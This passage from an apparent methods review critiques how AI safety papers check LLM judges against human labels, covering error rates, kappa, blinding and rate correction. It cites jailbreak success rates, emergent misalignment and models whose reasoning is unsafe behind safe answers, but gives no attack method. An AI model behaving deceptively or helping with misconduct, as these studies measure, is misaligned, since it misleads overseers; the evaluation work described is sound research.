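|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 |

With the proper denominators, the false positive rate is 10 / 77 = 13.0% and the false negative rate is 26 / 193 = 13.5%. The judge therefore flagged about one harmless response in eight and missed about one harmful response in seven, whereas Said and Sani call it "rarely too strict" and say it misses one violation in ten. They also treat the judge's average confidence of 0.99 in its own labels as reassuring, although those labels differed from the experts' on 13% of the sample.

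Dividing by the whole sample always makes an error rate look smaller, and the effect is greater for the rarer label. If 5% of responses were harmful and a judge missed every one, its "false negative rate" calculated this way would be 5%.

The reconstructed table also shows that Said and Sani probably misdescribe their kappa of 0.692. They present it as the agreement between their two experts, but it matches the kappa between the judge and the humans to three decimal places, and the other tables that fit the precision give 0.690 or less. A coincidence is possible but unlikely. If the figure does describe the judge, the paper contains no measure of how well the experts agreed with each other. The paper also does not explain how the experts' labels were combined. Readers who took 0.692 as the human figure might think that the judge agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other,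 which the paper does not establish.

Said and Sani conclude from the judge's misses that their attack success rates are "conservative lower bounds". This is right for the sample as a whole, where the judge flagged 65.6% of responses and the experts flagged 71.5%. But the judge has a false positive rate of 13.0% and a false negative rate of 13.5%, so false positives and misses cancel when about 49% of responses are harmful. When a smaller share is harmful, false positives outnumber misses and the judge overestimates the attack success rate. The corrected rates below assume that the error rates are the same for every wording.

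| Wording of the request | Judged unsafe | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 84.4% | 97.1% |
| Past and future combined | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Present | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Future | 42.8% | 40.5% |

The correction keeps the order the same and widens the gap between past and future from 42 to 57 points, so it strengthens the paper's main finding, but it does not support the claim about lower bounds. The difference for future-tense requests is too small to rely on, because the false positive rate is based on only 77 responses and could be from 7% to 22%. The correction is larger for Claude's responses to future-tense requests in Hausa, where it lowers the judge's 23.3% to 14.1%.

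The abstract highlights a 9.2-fold difference in safety between that combination and Gemini 3 Pro's responses to past-tense requests in English. The judge called 46 of Claude's 60 responses safe and 5 of Gemini's 60. But a judge that misses 13.5% of harmful responses would call about eight of 60 safe even if all 60 were harmful. Gemini's five safe responses could therefore all be errors, in which case the true count would be zero and the ratio undefined. The difference between the two models is certainly large, but the judge's error rate is too high to support a figure as exact as "9.2-fold".

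### Totals that match

Said and Sani also had GPT-4o judge 150 of the responses. They write that the two judges reached "identical consensus" on Claude because both found 40.0% of its responses safe. If each model contributed 50 responses, each judge found 20 of Claude's responses safe, but not necessarily the same 20. If the two sets of 20 didn't overlap at all, the judges agreed on only 10 of the 50 responses.

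Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a comparison of this kind as their only human check in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned three small models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini in ten languages, expecting the models to become safer. According to a GPT-4o judge, the share of unsafe responses instead rose for all three, from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points for Llama-3-8B.

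People labelled 300 responses from the fine-tuned models, ten for each language and model. The paper prints these totals:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 164 | 136 |
| GPT-4o | 150 | 150 |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as high agreement, with a discrepancy of 4.6%. The discrepancy is the difference between the totals, 14 responses out of 300, which equals the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. Disagreement is the sum of the two, so ten false alarms and ten misses would give 20 disagreements but a discrepancy of zero.

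The totals permit as few as 14 disagreements. If GPT-4o flagged all 136 responses that people called unsafe, plus another 14, the agreement rate is 286 / 300 = 95.3%. If the judge and the humans flagged entirely different responses, they agreed only that 14 were safe, and the rate is 4.7%. Kappa could be anywhere from −0.91 to 0.91. Nobody would expect GPT-4o to do as badly as the lower end, but the totals are equally consistent with agreement rates of about 75% and 95%, which would describe very different judges.

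The exact split of 150 and 150 is itself suspicious. The judge called 8.3%, 13.9% and 21.6% of the three fine-tuned models' responses unsafe, so a random draw of 100 responses from each model would contain about 44 flagged responses in total, not 150. Zhang and colleagues mention stratifying only by language and model, but they seem to have also balanced the sample by the judge's label, as Kumar and colleagues did. If so, they fixed the judge's total before anyone read a response, and the similarity of the two totals means even less.

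Balancing would also undermine the paper's remark that GPT-4o "grades harsher" than people. The table below shows three ways to get a difference of 14 and what each implies at the average judged rate of 14.6%. It counts all unflagged responses as judged safe.

| False alarms | Misses | Agreement rate in the sample | Implied true rate when 14.6% are judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 95.3% | 13.2% |
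| 24 | 10 | 88.7% | 18.0% |
| 44 | 30 | 75.3% | 27.4% |

GPT-4o is harsher than people in all three samples. In actual use, cleared responses are much more common than in the samples, and so are the misses among them, so GPT-4o would be harsher only in the first case. Just three misses against 17 false alarms in a sample are enough to reverse the result.

Translation adds another uncertainty. Fluent speakers labelled the responses in widely used languages, but for languages with little training data, such as Javanese, people labelled English versions from Google Translate. If GPT-4o labelled the originals, the human and GPT-4o labels in those languages were based on slightly different texts.

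Zhang and colleagues compare GPT-4o with Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same way, by total flags in each language. In English, GPT-4o flagged 9 of the roughly 315 responses and Claude flagged 8. Both models could have flagged anywhere from zero to eight of the same responses, and even with no overlap they would agree on about 95% of the responses.

The check also leaves out the models before fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether the judge treats the two versions alike. This matters because the fine-tuned models learned from o1-mini's refusals, which often discuss the sensitive topic at length, and Lin and colleagues' judge raised its false alarms on roughly that kind of response. For errors to explain Gemma's whole increase, GPT-4o would have to flag about one harmless response in six that it would not have flagged before fine-tuning, which seems unlikely. Qwen's increase of 2.6 points would take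 far fewer errors.

### What a reader can repair

Readers can correct these checks only as far as the published details allow. Lin and colleagues published all four cells, so a reader can easily replace 3/500 with 3/186. Kumar and colleagues published the two error counts and also explained how they drew the sample. Without that explanation, the 13 misses would look like a 6.5% error in a random sample of 200, and nobody could work out that the error grows as the judged rate falls. Readers can reconstruct Said and Sani's table only because they gave enough rounded percentages to leave a single solution. Their mistakes are easy to find because they published more than an agreement rate. A paper that made the same mistakes but reported only the 86.7% would have looked more reliable.

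The agreement rate can't be calculated from the totals Zhang and colleagues published. They would also have to publish the pairs of labels, or at least the number of responses that both GPT-4o and the human readers labeled unsafe. A reader could use that number and the totals to fill in the rest of the table.

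## Whether the human readers could see the judge's verdict

A table of agreement between a judge and people looks the same whether the people labelled the outputs themselves or approved labels they had already seen. To interpret the table, readers need to know what the researchers hid and from whom. A paper that calls its check "blind" may mean any of four things.

The human readers usually could not see the judge's verdict. People who have seen a verdict may lean towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They answered 25% if the wheel had shown 10, and 45% if it had shown 65.

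Researchers can also hide the experimental condition, such as which training method produced an output. Otherwise, readers who expect the new method to be safer may judge its outputs more leniently, which distorts the comparison between methods. Researchers can hide the hypothesis too, except when the authors do the labelling. Authors can still label outputs without seeing the judge's verdict or the condition. Finally, researchers can remove irrelevant cues from the judge's own prompt, such as the tested model's name or a score from an earlier evaluation.

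In the checks described so far, Liu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues hid both the judge's verdict and the condition from their annotators. Kumar and colleagues hid the verdict, but their annotators were two of the paper's authors, so they knew the hypothesis.

### Approving a score or giving one

Two benchmark papers from outside AI safety made opposite choices about whether to show human readers the judge's verdict. The first, *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested small models that inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. GPT-5 judged the models' written answers, giving each an overall score from 1 to 5 and four more specific scores. Five experts then checked a random sample of 370 judgments. They saw the reference answer, the model's answer, and GPT-5's scores and explanation, and recorded whether they agreed. They agreed with 93.8% of the judgments.

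*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging whether each answer matched a reference answer. Three annotators labelled 150 answers each, following the judge's instructions but without seeing its score or reasoning. Their labels matched the judge's on 93.1% of the 450 answers, with a kappa of 0.862.

| | Human: incorrect | Human: correct |
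|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 212 | 9 |
| Judge: correct | 22 | 207 |

(The text gives 225 answers for each of the judge's labels, but the rows add up to 221 and 229.)

The two percentages are almost the same, but 93.1% is how often people reached the judge's label on their own, and 93.8% is how often they did not object to its scores. Careless readers would lower the first rate and raise the second. An annotator who labelled the data-analysis answers at random would agree with the judge about half the time, while an expert who typed "y" every time without reading anything would count as agreeing every time. The experts also gave no scores of their own to compare with GPT-5's, so no one can calculate a kappa for it.

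Experts may also agree with a score that differs from the one they would have given. In one example from Arunan and colleagues, a model noticed a chip in the rim of a bottle but did not give its location, and GPT-5 scored the answer 4 overall. An expert who would have given it a 3 could still have entered "y". If experts accepted any score within one point of their own, a judge that scored every answer one point too high would have an agreement rate of 100%. It would also pass every answer that should have received a 2, because the benchmark's passing score is 3.

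Independent labels show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly lenient. It accepted 22 answers that the annotators rejected and rejected 9 that they accepted, so it marked 50.9% of the sample correct, compared with 48.0% for the annotators. The 93.8% agreement for GPT-5 implies about 23 disagreements, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5's scores were too high or too low.

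Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring and acknowledged that it minimises anchoring. They decided against it because assigning five related scores to hundreds of answers would tire the experts, and a smaller sample might not be meaningful. That is a fair concern, but GPT-5 also labelled each answer as accurate or not, and the experts could have done the same without seeing its label. This would probably have taken little more effort than reviewing five scores and an explanation.

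To limit anchoring, the study used experts who had not helped to prepare the questions and reference answers. These experts have no stake in the reference answers, but GPT-5's scores can still influence them.

Xu and colleagues used both designs in another part of their study. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had sorted 3,207 wrong answers by type of error, and annotators checked two samples of its labels.

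| What annotators saw | Cases | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and output, without Codex's label | 200 | 81.5% | 0.754 |
| Codex's label and its evidence | 200 | 89.0% | 0.872 |

The difference is 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about half a point to 14 points. The samples contained different cases, so showing the label may not be the only cause of the difference. The researchers deliberately included cases on the border between categories in the sample with visible labels, which should have lowered agreement. In the blind round, annotators who were unsure discussed the criteria before choosing a label, which may have raised agreement. The effect of showing the label could therefore be larger than 7.5 points.

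### How far a suggestion moves the reader

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of suggestions directly in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text identifying them as AI suggestions, or as highlighted options in the form.

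| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap if all five people had to choose a theme | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the crowd's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's F1 score, the kind of figure a paper would report as the model's accuracy, rose by 0.32 when people had seen its suggestions, even though its labels were the same throughout. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its plain-text suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions did not save time, although the groups that saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

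The suggestions also changed how common the themes appeared. The crowd found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without the suggestions and in 19 with them. The equivalent in a safety paper would be human readers reporting a rate of misbehaviour closer to the judge's after seeing its verdicts. Anyone who used their labels to correct the judge's rate would then correct it too little.

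Some of this shift may have been an improvement, because a person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no answer key, so it cannot separate reminders from undue influence. Schroeder and colleagues also chose an ambiguous task and acknowledge that specialists might react differently from crowdworkers. If people would agree with a judge 90% of the time anyway, showing them its labels can raise agreement much less.

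In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 people to eight versions of a task in which they checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. The versions differed in whether the first three suggestions were correct, whether people had to enter a correction when they rejected a figure, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Every version included suggestions, so the experiment does not measure how people would have done without them.

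People who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. This is relevant to the GPT-5 check, where an expert who agreed only had to type "y" but one who disagreed also had to give a reason. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and sceptics were better at finding errors. A team that has built an LLM judge may be less sceptical than other readers.

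A much smaller test found less reason to worry. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. Agreement fell only slightly when they labelled without seeing the model's answers, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers left the labels visible for another 160 texts. With two people and so few texts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The annotators had also seen how the model applied the labels before they worked blind.

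Visible verdicts can also raise agreement among the human readers. Beck and colleagues warn that when the same suggestions have influenced all the annotators, agreement among them may overstate the quality of their labels. Many papers, including *EUDAIMONIA*, compare agreement among humans with agreement between the judge and humans. If the readers in such a study had seen the verdicts, both figures could be too high, and a small gap between them would not show that the judge is reliable.

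The practice of showing people the judge's reasoning goes back to Zheng and colleagues in 2023, who showed GPT-4's reasoning to voters who had disagreed with its verdict. Those voters were willing to change 34% of their choices. Counting those changes would raise an agreement rate of 85% to about 90% (85 + 0.34 × 15) without any change in the judge's labels. The rate could not have fallen, because voters who already agreed with GPT-4 were not asked to reconsider.

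### What the condition can give away

In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), Eric So gave eight models documents with ambiguous warning signs about safety at a fictional company. Three LLM judges classified each model's assessment as conservative, neutral or permissive, and So used the majority label. Instructing the models to maximise profitability raised the share of permissive assessments by 6.8 percentage points.

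Two annotators coded a random sample of 100 assessments, balanced across the experimental conditions.

| Pair | Agreement rate, three labels | Kappa, three labels | Kappa, permissive or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 76% | 0.557 | 0.677 |
| Judges and annotator 1 | 76% | 0.550 | 0.705 |
| Judges and annotator 2 | 90% | 0.822 | 0.805 |

On the distinction that decides the main result, the judges agreed with each annotator at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But the paper does not specify whether the annotators could see the judges' labels or the condition. The 90% agreement with annotator 2 might mean that this annotator understood the categories the same way the judges did, or had seen their labels.

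Whether the annotators knew the condition matters just as much. The sample of 100 contains about 33 assessments from each of the three conditions, so an effect of 6.8% amounts to about two assessments. An annotator who knew which models had been told to maximise profit could create or remove that effect by changing two labels. Even if fully blinded, a sample of 100 would be too small to confirm the effect by itself.

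The check on the judges was much larger. The judges had originally been shown each model's reasoning, which could reveal the profit instruction, and mentions of profit might have biased their scores toward permissiveness. When So had all 3,600 assessments scored again with the reasoning hidden, 94% of the labels stayed the same and the effect was 6.7 points instead of 6.8. The roughly 216 changes almost cancelled out in the comparison. The visible reasoning therefore did not produce the effect. However, the assessments included short written explanations that may still have mentioned profit, so the judges were not necessarily blind to the condition.

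In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented violations of international law, then swapped the two countries and asked again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently a model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. Since the judge might also be biased about countries such as Russia or China, they also had it score a subset with the country names masked.

Masking lowered the scores for countries in conflict or political tension by 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. The study's main measure is the gap between the scores for countries in conflict or tension and those for a control group of fictional and uncontested countries. This gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B, so an error of 0.20 would be 40% of Gemma's gap but would hardly matter for Qwen's.

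Abboud and colleagues also had two people score 50 pairs of responses without seeing the scores from Claude, the judge. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.75 between the annotators but only 0.50 between Claude and the annotators. Half of the pairs were difficult cases that the researchers had picked for maximal disagreement. On the other half, a random sample, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. If the annotators had seen Claude's scores first, the gap might have been smaller for reasons unrelated to Claude's accuracy.

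Automated judges can also anchor on earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* examines judges whose prompts contain information about earlier evaluations, and concludes that seeing earlier scores compromises their independence. A second judge that sees the first judge's score is therefore no more independent than a human reader who sees it.

### Authors as annotators

Authors who rate answers themselves know the rubric well and cost nothing to hire, but they also know what they hope to find. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) is unusual in testing whether that hope affected the authors' labels. The paper studies whether models give different advice to users whose Chilean names suggest high or low social status. LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 for technicality and helpfulness. Four authors and one outsider rated 198 of those answers,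 with three people rating each.

| Rank correlation between two people's ratings | Two authors | Author and outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.281 | 0.347 |
| Helpfulness | 0.118 | 0.191 |

Abeliuk and colleagues found no evidence that the authors' involvement had inflated agreement, since the authors agreed with the outsider at least as well as with each other. But the comparison could only have revealed a large effect. If they divided the work evenly, each pair had about 59 answers in common, and even the averages over several pairs are uncertain by at least 0.1 in either direction.

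The correlation between the authors' ratings could also miss a bias that they share. Suppose all four authors rated answers to high-status users a quarter of a standard deviation too high, which is about the difference in helpfulness that the judge found for employment advice (0.26). This shared bias could produce the whole difference between the groups, but it would raise the correlation between two authors by less than 0.02, which is too little to notice.

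A more direct test would compare the gap between high-status and low-status users in the authors' ratings with the same gap in the outsider's ratings. Removing the names would be better still. The judges rated anonymised answers, and if the annotators did too, they had little opportunity to favour either group. Hiding the condition this way can protect a comparison even when annotators know the hypothesis.

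### When to show the verdict

Showing readers the verdict is useful for purposes that don't require an unbiased agreement rate, such as finding out why a judge makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues traced the cause of their judge's false alarms this way, and Gupta and colleagues used the same approach to refine the instructions for Bloom's judge. A judge's written explanation can also show that it misunderstood the rubric, even when its label is right.

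Showing the verdict may also save time, but the time saved adds little precision. If blind labelling takes 50% longer, as it did in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, reviewers could label about 247 outputs blind in the time they need to review 370 with the verdict visible. For an agreement rate near 94%, blind labelling would raise the margin of error from about 2.5 points to 3.0, which is a small increase compared with the 7.5-point difference between the two designs that Xu and colleagues tried.

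Researchers can have people label the outputs blind and save those labels before showing the labelers the judge's verdict and reasoning. The saved labels give the agreement rate, and the discussion afterwards helps explain the errors. If the discussion leads to a new rubric or judge prompt, the researchers need to measure agreement again on new outputs, because they have fitted the judge to the old ones.

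## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares eight human checks of LLM judges. The last row is a large check from *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models will help with research misconduct such as inventing data. Each of the eight illustrates a particular strength or weakness. They are not a random sample of the literature, so the table doesn't show how common each practice is.

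| Paper | Outputs checked | How sampled | Who labelled | Hidden from labellers | Statistic | Error direction | Response to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | not stated | not stated | the authors | not stated | none ("broadly agrees") | some failure cases listed | no change mentioned |
| Liu and colleagues (main audit) | 320 of 2,560 (12.5%) | random, 80 per condition | two annotators, a third for disagreements | verdict, condition | kappa, sensitivity, specificity, precision | more misses | rates kept, called conservative |
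| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | picked to cover the score range | the authors, number not stated | not stated | rank correlation | no systematic error found | judge's instructions revised beforehand |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5.1 system card) | "hundreds" | "by a variety of means" | experts | not stated | none | not stated | not stated |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 | only outputs a judge had flagged | the authors and paid labellers | the attack's changes to the prompt | precision | false alarms only, by design | success rates multiplied by precision |
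| Kumar and colleagues | 200 | 100 judged unsafe, 100 judged safe | two of the authors | verdict, model, training method | agreement rate | 13 misses, 1 false alarm | rates kept, called conservative |
| Lin and colleagues | 500 | five models, with and without the defence | annotators | verdict, condition | agreement rate, kappa | 43 false alarms, 3 misses | rates kept, called upper bounds |
| Meguimtsop and colleagues | 1,000 of 21,600 (4.6%) | 200 per type of prompt, balanced across models | three annotators | not stated | agreement rate, kappa | not stated | not stated |

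The number of outputs that people read ranges from 40 to 6,642, and the papers rarely explain how they chose it. An exception is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose auditors cut HarmBench's 400 test requests to 100 so that they could label enough outputs for every pair of model and attack. Most of the other sample sizes are round numbers. The margin of error depends much more on the number of outputs people read than on their share of the total. A random sample of 320 gives nearly the same margin of error whether it comes from 2,560 outputs or 250,000.

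A check can also contain too few outputs of the kind that matters. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models whose reasoning is unsafe while their final answer is safe, or the reverse. The automated labels matched the human majority on 92 of 100 outputs. But the judges found a mismatch between reasoning and answer in only 18 outputs, and people confirmed 15 of those. The three unconfirmed mismatches were among the eight errors, so the other five errors were mismatches that the judges missed. People therefore found at least 20 mismatches, and the judges labelled at most 75% of them correctly.

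### Agreement rates and what they leave open

The papers report agreement rates more often than error rates, but agreement rates don't show whether the judge's errors make scores too high or too low. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, compares Claude Opus 5.5's labels with human ones on 300 conversations. The labels agree on safety in 89.7% of them and on helpfulness in 88.0%. The 31 disagreements about safety could raise or lower the sample's safety rate by up to 10.3 percentage points, or they could cancel out. Both of Claude's labels matched the human ones in 261 conversations, so 28 of the 31 safety disagreements came with a disagreement about helpfulness. The judge seems to have misread some conversations altogether, and reading those 28 might reveal why. The human reviewers also inspected the disagreements before the final count, which may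 have raised the agreement rate.

A large sample does not solve the problem either. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), experts labelled 1,920 answers as better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer, and the judge agreed with them on 98.4% of the safety labels. If nearly all the answers were equivalent in safety, a judge that always chose "equivalent" would do about as well.

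Some papers compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests AI agents in automatically generated scenarios, two annotators labelled each of 160 runs and agreed on 80.0% of them. The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time. It contradicted both annotators on 19 of the 128 runs on which they agreed, or 14.8%. A third person who agreed with each annotator 80% of the time would have contradicted both on 12.5% of those runs. The judge is therefore about as reliable as another annotator, though its errors could still be mostly in the same direction.

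*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) uses the same comparison to defend a judge that decides whether a model holds its position or capitulates when challenged. On 30 items labelled by two people, kappa was 0.395 between the people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and each person. The researchers conclude that ambiguous labels, rather than a systematic failure of the judge, cause most of the errors. Thirty items are too few to establish this, since the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.4 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. If people agree so poorly on what counts as capitulation, a capitulation rate is hard to interpret whether a person or the judge assigns the labels.

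### Readers, blinding and the response to errors

Three of the eight papers in the table state that labellers could not see the judge's verdict. The auditors in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, knew that a judge had flagged every output they labelled. If this influenced them, it probably made them more willing to call an output harmful, in which case the judge's true precision would be even lower than the audit found.

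Outside safety research, *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents that receive faulty data from their tools, used both designs in turn. Three people labelled each of 100 runs without seeing the automatic labels, then saw those labels and recorded whether they agreed. The researchers treat the blind labels as their main evidence.

The readers range from authors to paid labellers, and their background can change the result. Measuring this effect requires two groups to label the same outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest among the eight, but the auditors reviewed only 90 of the paid labellers' assignments. Narayanan audited 13 existing datasets for an experiment on this question and ruled out DICES because all its responses came from a single model, even though 123 people from several groups had rated every item.

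Only *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected its rates for the errors it found. Four other papers, by Liu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Said and Sani (who studied requests in English and Hausa), kept their rates and added a remark about the direction of the errors. All four remarks imply that the paper's main result is, if anything, stronger than it looks, and each could be right. However, researchers who find that a judge's errors exaggerate their result have more reason to replace the judge before publication and, if they keep it, less reason to mention the direction of the errors. Most published remarks of this kind will therefore probably be reassuring.

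### Agreement for each type of prompt

Meguimtsop and colleagues wrote 270 research scenarios and tested 16 models on five versions of each. Four versions ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and the fifth is a benign request about the same situation. GPT-5.5 judged whether the model had refused. Meguimtsop and colleagues report a single kappa of 0.857 between the judge and humans in the abstract, but give separate figures for each version in the appendix.

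| Version | Refusal rate by the judge's labels | All three annotators agreed | Judge agreed with their majority | Kappa, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Overt | 79.4% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.62 |
| Overt | 55.5% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.86 |
| Covert | 45.4% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.55 |
| Most Covert | 28.3% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.91 |

Agreement is lowest for Covert prompts but highest for Most Covert ones, so subtlety alone can't explain the differences. The researchers wrote the Most Overt and Covert versions by hand, and many of these ask for advice, such as how to present an unfinished experiment. A model then rewrote them as Overt and Most Covert versions, which ask for a finished product such as a row of results. It is clear whether an answer supplies the row, but advice can both help with misconduct and warn against it. This may be why the handwritten versions were harder for both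 the people and the judge to score.

Ambiguity does not fully explain why the judge matched the annotators less often on Covert prompts. The annotators were about as divided over the Most Overt versions, yet the judge matched their majority ten percentage points more often there. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, did no better on Covert prompts, matching the majority on 76.6%. The two judges agreed on 92.4% of the Covert responses in the full dataset, so they probably share many errors.

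The separate figures strengthen one of the benchmark's results and weaken another. The main finding is that models fail to refuse 71.7% of Most Covert requests. The judge's labels differed from the human majority's on only 7 of the 200 responses checked for that version, which could change the sample's rate by at most 3.5 points. For Covert prompts, they differed on 44 of 197, which could change the rate by up to 22 points. That is more than the 10-point difference between the Overt and Covert refusal rates, and the paper doesn't state whether the judge's errors overcount or undercount refusals.

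The overall kappa of 0.857 is also higher than the kappa for the four misconduct versions alone, which is about 0.77 (the judge agreed with the majority on 707 of 797 responses, or 88.7%). The overall figure seems to include the separate labels for benign requests, "helpful compliance" and "false refusal". The judge and annotators could hardly confuse these with the labels for misconduct requests, so including them raises kappa. The evidence for this is that a kappa of 0.857 with 90.8% agreement implies a chance agreement of 0.36, while two raters who agreed that often using only two labels would have a chance agreement of at least about 0.50.

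A smaller check could not have shown these differences. With 197 responses, the 95% interval for the judge's agreement on Covert prompts is 71% to 83%. With 20 responses per version, or 100 in all, that interval would have been about 56% to 91%, and the interval for Overt prompts would have overlapped it.

### How often papers check their judges

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) counts how often papers in a neighbouring field check LLM judges against human judgment. It collected 14,171 papers from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed 3,334 on tasks that involve generating text, such as translation and summarisation. Of these, 679 used LLM judges, and 254 of the 679 (37.4%) validated the judge against people. The abstract gives a lower figure, "fewer than 8%", because it divides the 254 by all 3,334 papers, most of which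 used no LLM judge.

To count as validation, a paper had to compare the judge with people on the same outputs and report a figure for agreement or correlation. The definition doesn't require blinding or a minimum sample size, so an agreement rate on 20 outputs would qualify. Another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human raters but didn't compare them, although in 76.3% of these papers both had rated at least one of the same qualities.

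Yang and colleagues used three language models to determine whether each paper used LLM judges and whether it used human evaluation. A fourth model verified the answers, then decided whether the papers that used both had compared them. Nine researchers checked the decisions about comparison on 90 papers, with two researchers for each paper. The two researchers agreed with each other on 75.6% of the papers (kappa 0.45). Yang and colleagues then merged each pair's annotations, and the model agreed with the merged annotations on 88.9% of the papers (kappa 0.67).

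The published totals imply that the model was wrong about 6 of the 72 papers in which it had found a comparison and 4 of the 18 in which it had found none. Applying these error rates to all 433 papers that used both methods gives about 273 that made a comparison, or 40% of the papers with LLM judges. Because the second error rate is based on only 18 papers, anything from 37% to 46% is plausible. The true share could be higher still, because in another check about 16% of the papers that the models had labelled as using LLM judges did not use them.

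Even papers that validate a judge may check it only on a broad label. In 70 hand-coded papers, the judges' correlations with human judgments were moderately high for overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Of these, 13 had no human expert, 21 had one to four, 10 had five to 19, and 5 had 20 or more. Cohen's kappa was the most common measure of agreement, but only 13 of the 49 studies reported it.

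The figure of 13 studies without an expert is probably too high. The review's own list gives the number of experts as "not specified" for seven of them, and those seven may have had experts they didn't report. The other categories don't show how thorough the checks were, because they count experts rather than the outputs checked. They also include experts who only wrote reference answers for the judge to use.

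Neither review counts AI safety papers separately. Yang and colleagues mention 47 papers on dialogue systems that used LLM judges, mostly GPT-4 or GPT-4o, to score safety, but they don't report how many of the 47 compared those scores with human judgment.

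## Correcting a reported rate with human labels

Most of the papers described so far used human labels to validate a judge, then reported the judge's rate unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that researchers who do this pay for expert ratings and then leave them out of the main analysis. Researchers can use the same labels to estimate the rate that people would have found if they had read every output.

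### The standard correction

The correction starts from the earlier formula for the judged rate, sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b), where b is the base rate. Collecting the terms that contain b gives

judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × b + (1 − specificity)

and solving for b gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms the judge would raise if every output were harmless. The denominator is Youden's J, and dividing by it corrects for the positives the judge missed. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It accounts for both false alarms and misses, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by precision, which does not correct for misses.

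In the main audit by Liu and colleagues of emergent misalignment without fine-tuning, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.851 and a specificity of 0.989 over 320 answers, 80 from each condition. In the condition that used risky financial advice as examples, the judge flagged 27.5% of the answers, so the corrected rate is (0.275 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.851 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.264 / 0.840 = 31.4%.

| Condition (80 answers each) | Judge | Corrected | Human |
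|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, examples | 27.5% | 31.4% | 31.3% |
| Finance, documents | 0.0% | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sports, examples | 26.3% | 29.9% | 26.3% |
| Sports, documents | 0.0% | −1.3% | 1.3% |

The correction works almost perfectly for the finance examples, but it moves the sports rate away from the human one and gives impossible negative rates for the two document conditions. These errors arise because it applies the same pooled error rates to every condition. In the sports examples, the judge's false alarms and misses cancelled out, so its rate needed no correction. In the document conditions, the judge flagged none of the 159 harmless answers, but the pooled specificity implies about one false alarm in 80 answers. Subtracting that from zero gives a negative rate.

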